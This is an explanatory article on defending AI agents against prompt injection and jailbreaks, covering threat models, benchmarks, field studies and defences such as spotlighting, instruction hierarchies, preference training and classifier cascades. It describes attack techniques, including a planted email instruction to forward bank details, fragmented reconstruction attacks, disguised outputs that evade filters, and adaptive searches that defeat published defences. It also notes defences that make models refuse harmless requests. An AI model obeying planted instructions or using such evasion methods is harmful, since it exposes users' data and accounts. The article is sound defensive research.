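# Defending AI systems against prompt injection and jailbreaking, including attacks not yet discovered

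## Prompt injection, jailbreaking and the system around the model

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two kinds of attack on large language models. In a prompt injection, a model follows text from an outside party as if it were an instruction from the model's developer or user. In a jailbreak, a user finds an input that gets the model to give help its developer has forbidden, such as directions for making a weapon. Both work because a language model receives its instructions in ordinary prose, just like the material it processes. But they put different people at risk, and a defence that works well against injection may do nothing to stop jailbreaks.

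Prompt injection became a more pressing problem once developers built agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, a browser or a database. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that, according to security researcher Ariel Fogel, a successful injection once produced only a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions.

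### How the system around a model works

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each possible next token is. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. An assistant produces all its output this way, so the software must first gather all the relevant text into one sequence, called the context.

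Several parties write parts of the context. The developer supplies descriptions of the available tools and a system prompt, which holds standing instructions about the assistant's job. The user types a request, and the software may add documents from a database. Separators mark where each part begins and what kind of text it is. The model may write out some reasoning before it produces a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives details such as an email's address, subject line and body. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and pastes the result back into the context, and the cycle repeats. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the vulnerability to the way agents keep trusted and untrusted text in a single memory, whereas a conventional program has separate channels for different inputs.

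The model cannot send an email. It can only write a request for another program to send one, and that program can block the request. Many of the stronger defences depend on this separation between request and action.

### Where the two attacks differ

An injection is indirect when the hostile text arrives in a web page, email, file or tool result, so the attacker need not use the assistant. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the application, as when a visitor to a shop's support bot overrides the shop's instructions. A direct injection can look much like a jailbreak because the attacker types the input in both cases. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, quotes the distinction drawn by Simon Willison, the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He says prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted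 and untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak targets the safety measures inside the model.

Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, and usage is still inconsistent. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references file jailbreaking under prompt injection: the 2025 risk list of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI. Anyone comparing incident counts or product claims has to check which meaning applies.

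In an indirect injection, an outsider misuses the user's authority to act. The user is a victim and can help with the defence, for example by refusing to approve a suspicious payment. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so asking for confirmation achieves nothing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that jailbreaks usually concern content that is dangerous to the public, while injections target specific users by stealing their data or changing their files. Software can block an email to a stranger's address, but when the harm is the text of the answer, there may be no later action to block.

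### An example: the mail assistant

Suppose an assistant has separate tools for reading the user's mailbox, checking the user's calendar and sending mail from the user's account. The user asks it to answer a supplier's message from that morning and propose a free time on Thursday. The assistant uses the first tool to read the mailbox, and the supplier's message enters its context. Below a routine question about delivery dates, the message contains a passage telling the assistant to find recent messages with bank details and forward them to an outside address.

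If the model follows the instructions, its next tool calls search the mailbox and send the results out. The mail server processes these messages as ordinary mail from an authorised account. The attacker hasn't stolen a password or exploited a bug in the conventional sense.

A threat model states what an attacker controls, knows and wants. For the mail assistant it looks like this:

| Part of the system | Who controls it | Trusted? |
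|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Developer | Yes |
| Software that runs tool calls | Developer | Yes |
| The request | User | Yes against injection, no against jailbreaking |
| Incoming mail, including subject lines and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | No |
| Calendar entries | User, and anyone whose invitations reach the calendar | In part |

The attacker can write anything in a message and send as many messages as the mail provider will deliver. A prudent defender also assumes that the attacker knows which model and tools the assistant uses. The attacker cannot edit the system prompt, read the mailbox directly or tamper with the software.

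The most obvious loss is exfiltration, in which private data reaches someone not entitled to it. If the mailbox receives password resets and login codes, the attacker can use them to get into the user's other accounts. The attacker might also send mail in the user's name or learn from the calendar when the user will be away. An assistant that can't send anything can still do damage, because a false summary may persuade the user to make a fraudulent payment themselves.

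Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The mail assistant has all three. Poireault reports that Fogel considers the trifecta a helpful rule of thumb but warns that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of its elements.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

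Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a program pastes web form input directly into an SQL command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the form and read or change the whole database. A parameterised query prevents this by fixing the command in advance and passing the visitor's input separately, as a value that the database engine never interprets as a command.

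In December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against applying this picture to language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C grants that the two attacks look alike. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, hidden text in the CV can tell the model to approve the candidate, so data acts as an instruction. But in a database, instructions and data differ in kind and the engine can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. David C therefore sees detecting attacks, training models to prioritise real instructions and marking which text is data as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has, and proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable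 deputy".

The phrase adapts an idea from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

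The compiler had two sources of authority, the user's and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. Screening file names would not have helped much, because the set of sensitive files kept changing and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and could give only capabilities the user already held.

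Programmers can repair a compiler this way because they can make it specify the authority for each write. David C argues that no equivalent repair exists for a language model. When the mail assistant writes a tool call, the user's request and the supplier's message have both shaped the output, and nothing in it reliably shows which one prompted the call.

Research on "role confusion", quoted by Willison, provides some experimental support for this account. It found that models identify the speaker partly from the style of a passage, as well as from the separators around it. When the researchers rewrote hostile text to look less like the format a model expected in a given role, average attack success in their dataset fell from 61% to 10%, though a human reader would have understood both versions the same way.

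The NCSC argument explains why a model on its own comes with no guarantee. It does not show how often attacks succeed, and training could make them rare. It also does not rule out guarantees for the system as a whole, since the software that executes tool calls can separate code from data. David C recommends a system-level rule, taken from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, a mail assistant would lose its sending tool when it opened a stranger's message, which would prevent the theft but also stop the assistant from answering the supplier.

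### Recognition defences and structural defences

A recognition defence works only if it identifies the attack. Examples include training a model to ignore planted instructions, marking untrusted text, and running filters, which are classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. A structural defence limits what the system can do, whatever text the model has read. For example, if the mail software blocks all messages to addresses outside the user's contacts, the supplier's message can't cause an email to be sent to one of those addresses, however persuasive it is.

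Recognition leaves the assistant's abilities intact, and it is hard to do without for jailbreaks, where the harm is often the text itself. Its weakness is that an attacker can always find another wording, which is why David C warns in particular against blocking known phrases. Structural defences avoid this problem, but they make the assistant less useful and are only as good as their rules. Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands made the attacker's work easier, because the list already contained every command the attack needed.

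### How researchers test defences

Researchers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ greatly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts at a task would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

A static test uses attacks fixed beforehand, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) prefers adaptive tests because an attacker who reads each response and revises the next attempt can learn where a defence fails. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but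 the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against the majority. Against two defences that rely on how the prompt is laid out, static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Those two results came from AgentDojo, the benchmark that appears most often in work on agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates workplaces in which an agent handles office work, team chat, banking and travel bookings. Each workplace has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and each pairing of a task with a goal makes one security case. The office workplace closely resembles the mail assistant, with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Its 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals give 240 of the 629 cases in the first version. By June 2026 the total had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt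 Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Code checks the final state of the simulation, for example whether a particular email went out, so the result doesn't depend on a second model that the injection might also mislead. AgentDojo reports both the attack success rate and the share of user tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack, so a defence cannot score well overall by making the agent useless.

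Wang and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies in full. A defence that ignores outside text does well on these tasks but fails when the request depends on that text, as in "do what the supplier asks if the date is free".

Human attackers alone do not make a test adaptive. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an assistant and make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 messages, and none succeeded. This is encouraging for a real mail assistant with only a short security prompt. But the assistant had instructions not to reply, so the attackers could learn very little from their attempts. The model was also Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained specifically to resist injection, and Irarrázaval suspects that smaller or less capable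 models would have done worse.

### Attacks in the wild in 2026

Planted instructions are now easy to find on the public web, though most are crude. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of these. In the main crawl, the site's own operator had planted four-fifths of the injections. Common aims across the whole collection were to keep AI systems from using content, to detect bots and to improve the site's reputation. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise such pages, compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's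 structure was preserved. The search could find only wordings that resembled known ones, so it would tend to miss a careful attacker's work.

In April 2026 Google published a similar scan and found mostly pranks, search-engine manipulation and experiments, with few attempts at data theft and no significant amount of advanced attacks. But detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan did not cover most social media.

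Criminal campaigns have also appeared. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation page with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The security company Zscaler, which found the page, tested it on 26 models, and four paid. A case from October closely resembles the mail assistant example. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages that carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden text that could lead an assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda, which analysed the messages, did not say how widespread the campaign was.

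In OWASP's August 2026 ranking, practitioners again placed prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications, although recorded incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the practitioners' vote carried three-quarters of the weight and incident data the rest, and 6,639 of the 7,714 incidents collected were detailed enough to classify. OWASP attributes the mismatch to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard against injection and so fewer clean exploits reach public databases.

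That may be right, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed injections or if criminals still found ordinary fraud cheaper. Google leans towards the second explanation, noting that attackers used to regard these attacks as exotic and difficult. It expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

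## Defences that recognise attacks: training, marking and filters

Defences that recognise attacks work at different stages as a model reads text and makes tool calls. Developers can mark outside text before the model reads it, and train the model to give that text less authority than the user's request. The main defence against jailbreaks is to filter what users type and what the model writes. Developers can also scan each email or web page for planted instructions before it enters the context.

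### Marking outside text

Spotlighting alters the text a model receives and leaves the model itself unchanged. The software transforms a document before adding it to the context. The system prompt describes the transformation and tells the model never to obey anything written in that form, but the model still produces its usual summary or answer. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space with a rare character, which marks the whole passage. Encoding converts the document into a scheme such as base64, which a large enough model can decode as it reads.

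Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents, each telling the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning in the system prompt had almost no effect. Delimiters halved an attack success rate of about 60%, datamarking cut it to about 3% on summaries, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at its tasks, but GPT-4 could handle the encoded text. The researchers advised against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbol can imitate it.

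That was one crude attack on models from 2023. In newer tests, the benefit depends heavily on the model. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace benchmark. Spotlighting reduced attack success from 5.8% to 0.9% on Qwen3.8-27B but raised it from 39.5% to 43.9% on Gemma-4-12B.

Google's work on its own assistant suggests one reason for the unevenness. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes inserting a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Further experiments traced most of the benefit to a side effect: the markers break up the tokens of the planted instruction, making the model less likely to react to it. If so, the markers do little to help the model identify who wrote the text.

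### Training the model to rank its sources

OpenAI tried to teach that distinction directly. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the parts of the context by privilege, with system messages at the top, user messages below them and tool results at the bottom. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that a developer has set up to sell cars should comply if the user asks it to speak Spanish, but if the user tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the request, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

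The researchers built the training data differently for compatible and hostile instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and scattered them across the ranks. The target was the response the model would give to the whole request. For hostile instructions, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen them. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections for web search results, rewarding it whenever it confused the first. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the examples, using supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

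Defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Robustness to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although the training set contained no jailbreaks. But the training also made the model ignore or decline some harmless requests. The researchers treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as hostile, a shortcut that later caused problems for agents.

The ranking depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to text that the software has labelled as privileged. An attacker who can forge the label therefore benefits from the training. More recent work has made the ranking finer. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and builds the severity of a violation into the training loss.

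Two academic defences, StruQ and SecAlign, use ordinary code to guard against forged labels. As *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, both reserve special delimiters to separate instructions from data, and a filter strips those delimiters out of any outside text. The model then learns to follow only the instructions on the trusted side. *StruQ* (2024) teaches this with supervised examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the target response carries out only the real one.

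*SecAlign* (2024) uses pairs of responses to the same contaminated input, one that answers the user and one that obeys the injection. It trains on them with direct preference optimisation, whose loss for each pair is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the contaminated input, y⁺ the response to the user, y⁻ the response to the attacker, π the model being trained, and π₀ a frozen copy of that model from before training. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences between π and π₀ affect the loss. The loss falls when, relative to π₀, training raises the probability of y⁺ by more than it raises that of y⁻.

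In SecAlign's own tests, attacks built by automated optimisation succeeded 89% and 97% of the time against two undefended models. StruQ remained vulnerable, but the attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ. These results did not carry over well to other tasks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) later reported a 72% success rate against SecAlign on one benchmark, using the same type of attack.

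### A training method from 2026

Dhouib and colleagues found that this kind of training can make agents too wary of tool results. In one example, a user tells an agent to change a password without asking for further help. The undefended model fetches the verification code through its tools and changes the password, while the defended model stops and asks the user for the code. Its training repeatedly discouraged following instructions in tool results and included few examples in which following them was right.

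Their method, RAISED, uses a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The copy writes small working environments, each with tools, a user request and a program that checks success, and it favours tasks that can't be finished without following legitimate guidance in a tool result. It solves the tasks and then writes injections for some of the tool results. A trainable copy, the student, processes the same task with or without the injections, and training minimises

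Σᵢ KL( qᵢ ‖ p(· | hᵢ′) )

where qᵢ is the teacher's probability distribution over the next token at position i, recorded on the clean text. The student's distribution p is based on hᵢ′, the text so far in either its clean or its injected form. KL divergence measures how far two distributions differ and is zero when they match. The student therefore learns to behave as if the injection weren't there, and on clean text it stays close to the original model.

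On AgentDojo with Gemma-4-12B, RAISED cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 1.0%. The share of user tasks completed fell from 84.5% to 83.5% when there was no attack and rose from 64.0% to 80.5% under attack. SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign, had nearly the same attack success rate but completed only 77.3% of tasks when there was no attack. The gap in task completion was wider on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside text may contain instructions the agent should follow. RAISED completed 60.0% of tasks there, compared with 45.6% for SecAlign++.

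An overtrained model can look good if it is judged only by its attack success rate. Doubling the number of SecAlign++ training steps on another model, Nemotron, lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but it also lowered the model's score on a Python programming test from 64.6% to 13.4%.

Dhouib and colleagues claim robustness only to static attacks. They also tried PISmith, a program that learns to attack a particular model by trial and error. In most configurations none of its attempts earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They did not count this as evidence of robustness and called adaptive attacks an open question.

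*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines which attacks make good training material. Against one small model, the attack generator PISmith succeeded on 69% of training tasks and a rival generator on 33%. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the strongest of three new attacks still succeeded against the model in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% after training on the rival's. He, Wang and colleagues think PISmith kept rewording a few strategies. They built a generator that earns extra reward for attacks that succeed in ways its earlier strategies don't explain. Adaptive search succeeded against agents trained with their full method in 0% to 10% of cases, though the test used only 40 pairs of tasks and attacker goals, about 250 attempts per pair and a small attacking model. Even with no successes in 40 pairs, the true rate could be about 7%.

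Results of this kind don't guarantee that a defence will work. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a model follows a rule learned in training with some probability, which depends on the input and its context.

### Filtering requests and answers

Jailbreak filters screen the conversation for forbidden content. The best documented are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that work across many forbidden requests. They focus on blocking detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

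The process begins with a written "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it may allow explaining school chemistry but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gave the rules to a model without safety training and had it write requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translated and paraphrased the examples and applied known jailbreak techniques to them. A model also generated new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. When a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new data.

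The system uses two filters, both language models fine-tuned on this data. The input filter reads the whole prompt and decides whether to block it. After each token of the answer, the output filter scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, based on the text so far, and stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold. Its training loss adds up the prediction errors at every token, plus a term that keeps the filter good at next-token prediction. Because the system can't undo a decision to stop, training gradually shifts from scoring each token position separately to using the highest score so far.

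The red-teamed prototype was a different system from the version behind the headline figures. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak in the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for each report. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success exposed a bug in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the filter was triggered. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for it to be deployed.

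The later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and a constitution about chemical weapons. In automated tests with attacks held out of the training data, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had found one universal jailbreak.

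### Why input and output belong together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the separate input and output filters. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a forbidden request in harmless-looking fragments through a longer text and has the model reassemble it, so the input filter detects no openly harmful request. In output obfuscation, the user gets the model to disguise its answer from the output filter, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings" so that the text appears to be about cooking.

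Each filter reads only half of the exchange and lacks the context needed to interpret it. The prompt sets up the code and the answer uses it, so a classifier that reads both can work out what the "flavorings" are. A request split into fragments also tends to become visible once the model starts answering, because the fragments come together in the output. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and scores the answer as the model generates it.

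These disguises also have a drawback for the attacker, because they make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%. The wide gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

The exchange classifier increased the compute needed for filtering by half, because it ran a larger model over every answer. To reduce this, the team used a cascade, in which a lightweight filter checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more compute. The first filter can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check. When the first filter was a small language model, it passed on about 10% of traffic. It still had to read everything, however, and accounted for about 77% of the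 remaining compute.

### Probing the model's internal state

The final system replaced that first stage with a probe of the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

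Training the probe takes some care, because the labels describe whole exchanges while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful and a harmless exchange may open with the same words, and an ordinary loss would push the probe towards 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. They then weight the error at each position by

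wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ/τ)

where zₜ is the averaged score before its conversion to a probability, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Positions that look harmless count for almost nothing, so the probe can stay calm through an innocent opening. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy weight and a heavy penalty.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads and scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. The combination works better than either classifier alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated than those of two external classifiers.

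The researchers compared four systems on high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Compute for filtering (first system = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
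| Two-stage cascade of classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that the last system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0 and has a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries. It measured the refusal rate over a month in which the system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found no universal jailbreak.

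The savings in compute are large enough to accept as reported, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding only one could partly be luck. The systems also protected different models, and the bounty terms and questions changed. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's "87% drop" in refusals compares the new system with the 0.38% rate of early 2025, but the refusal rate of the separate filters in the table had already fallen to 0.073%.

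Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, since an attacker can trick a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) offer some independent support in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*. They found that jailbreak and benign prompts form distinct patterns inside several open models. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, skipping the layers where the jailbreak pattern was strongest blocked 78% of attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of benign prompts. Disrupting normal behaviour on the other 6% would be far too much for a public assistant. The results show that the patterns exist, but not how well they survive an attacker who is trying to suppress them.

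### Detecting instructions in retrieved text

A jailbreak filter would do little to protect the mail assistant, because an injected instruction can be on a harmless topic. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a numbered account. The request is an ordinary errand when it comes from the user, but may be an attack when it appears in a supplier's email. The difference is who wrote it and whether the user wanted it done. The planted passage may also be a tiny part of a long document.

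An injection detector checks retrieved text for attempts to direct the model. This is hard because much legitimate text also does this. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation has to change an agent's behaviour, or the agent would never learn to use the tool. They compare the problem to securing programs that load new code while running, which is still difficult.

Some detectors, such as PromptGuard and PIGuard, are classifiers that score the text itself. DataSentinel gives a separate model a simple task with a known answer, adds the suspect text and checks whether the model still gives that answer. If it doesn't, the text has probably diverted the model. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the retrieved text probably caused the call.

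He and colleagues compared all four on AgentDojo, using the small model Qwen3-4B and averaging over five static attacks.

| Detector | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 36.1% | 57.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |

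Every detector reduced both attack success and the share of user tasks completed under attack. A system that catches a jailbreak can refuse the request, but one that catches an injection still has to answer a legitimate user, who may need information in the flagged text. PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel discard the whole flagged tool result. In the mail example, they would discard the question about delivery dates along with the attack. Anyone who wanted to stop the assistant from handling a message could plant an obvious injection in it.

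The averages also don't show how much the results depend on the style of attack. PromptGuard stopped two of the five attacks completely, but another succeeded 31% of the time. Speed varied too, and on office tasks DataSentinel increased the average run time from 4.4 seconds to 43.8.

As with jailbreaks, more context helps detection, because a detector that reads only an email can't tell whether the user asked for the actions described in it. He and colleagues train their agent to check in its reasoning, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an instruction and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request. On their hardest static attack, training with these checks raised the share of user tasks completed from 45% to 57%, and attack success fell from 3.6% to 2.4%.

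### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose one message in 100,000 contains an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages. That false-alarm rate matches the refusal rate of Anthropic's latest classifiers, and the assumed attack rate is close to the eight injections per million pages that Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web.

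Among 100,000 messages, the detector catches the one attack with probability 0.95. It also flags 0.05% of the other 99,999, which is about 50 messages. The chance that a flagged message is really an attack is

0.95 / (0.95 + 50) ≈ 1.9%

There are about 50 false alarms for every real attack flagged. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change this ratio, because nearly all the flags come from harmless messages. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would increase the share of flags that are real attacks to about 16%.

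Whether 50 false alarms per 100,000 messages are tolerable depends on their consequences and the volume of messages. Someone who receives 100 messages a day would see a false alarm about every three weeks. That is a minor nuisance if the assistant asks for confirmation, but more serious if it silently drops the message. A mail provider handling a billion messages a day would face 500,000 false alarms daily, far too many for people to review.

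A cascade makes these numbers bearable partly because most of the probe's mistakes use only a little computing time instead of causing refusals. At the escalation rate Anthropic measured, the probe would pass 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges to the second stage, which would refuse about 50. If the probe could refuse exchanges by itself, users would face 5,500 refusals.

The second is that a later stage can check each message much more thoroughly because it handles far fewer of them. Suppose the mail system sends its 51 or so flagged messages to a large model that also receives the user's request and the planned tool calls. If this stage confirms 90% of the real attacks and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms, it would produce an expected 0.86 true alarms and 1 false one per 100,000 messages. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, and the large model would process only about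 one message in 2,000.

However, the detection rate falls, from 95% to 85.5% in this example, because an attack escapes if any stage clears it. The gain shrinks if the later stage makes the same mistakes as the earlier one, so it helps to combine detectors that work on different evidence, such as a probe and an external classifier. The 95% figure holds only for a fixed mix of attacks, not against an adaptive attacker.

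## How much protection layers of filters add

Developers often run several filters on the same traffic, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and any one of them can block a message by itself. If their mistakes are independent, so that a miss by one filter makes a miss by another no more likely, the share of attacks that get past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

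Adding filters also causes more false alarms, because any one filter can block a message on its own, whereas in the mail cascade a later stage had to confirm each alarm. Three filters that each wrongly block 0.05% of harmless messages could together block up to 0.15%.

The benefit shrinks dramatically if the filters tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of attacks fool all three for a shared reason, while each filter still misses 10% overall. Each then misses another 5 attacks per 100 for reasons of its own. If those remaining mistakes are independent, the share that gets past all three is

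0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

This total of 5.01% is fifty times the earlier figure, though each filter would score the same as before when tested alone. Adding a fourth filter with the same blind spot would lower the total only to 5.00%. A much worse filter, one that missed half of all attacks but did so at random, would lower it to 2.5%. The protection a new layer adds therefore depends on how many attacks it catches that get past all the others, which can be measured by running the same attacks through the whole stack.

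### Why filters fail on the same attacks

Filters trained on similar data tend to have similar gaps. Three of the injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are all versions of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, fine-tuned on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. An automated search beat the first two more than 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notices, which a detector can't flag out of context without also flagging a lot of genuine mail.

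Filters with different designs can miss the same attack if they rely on the same evidence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites using screenshots. The attack pages showed harmless-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to malicious destinations that did not appear in the screenshot. A detector that classifies the image and a guard that compares the next click with the user's task both need to know the button's destination to recognize the attack, but neither has that information.

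A third cause is limited computing power. A filter has to read all the traffic, so developers usually make it smaller than the model it guards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that an attacker may be able to talk to a capable model in a language or encoding that a weaker filter does not understand. Several small filters could all fail on that conversation.

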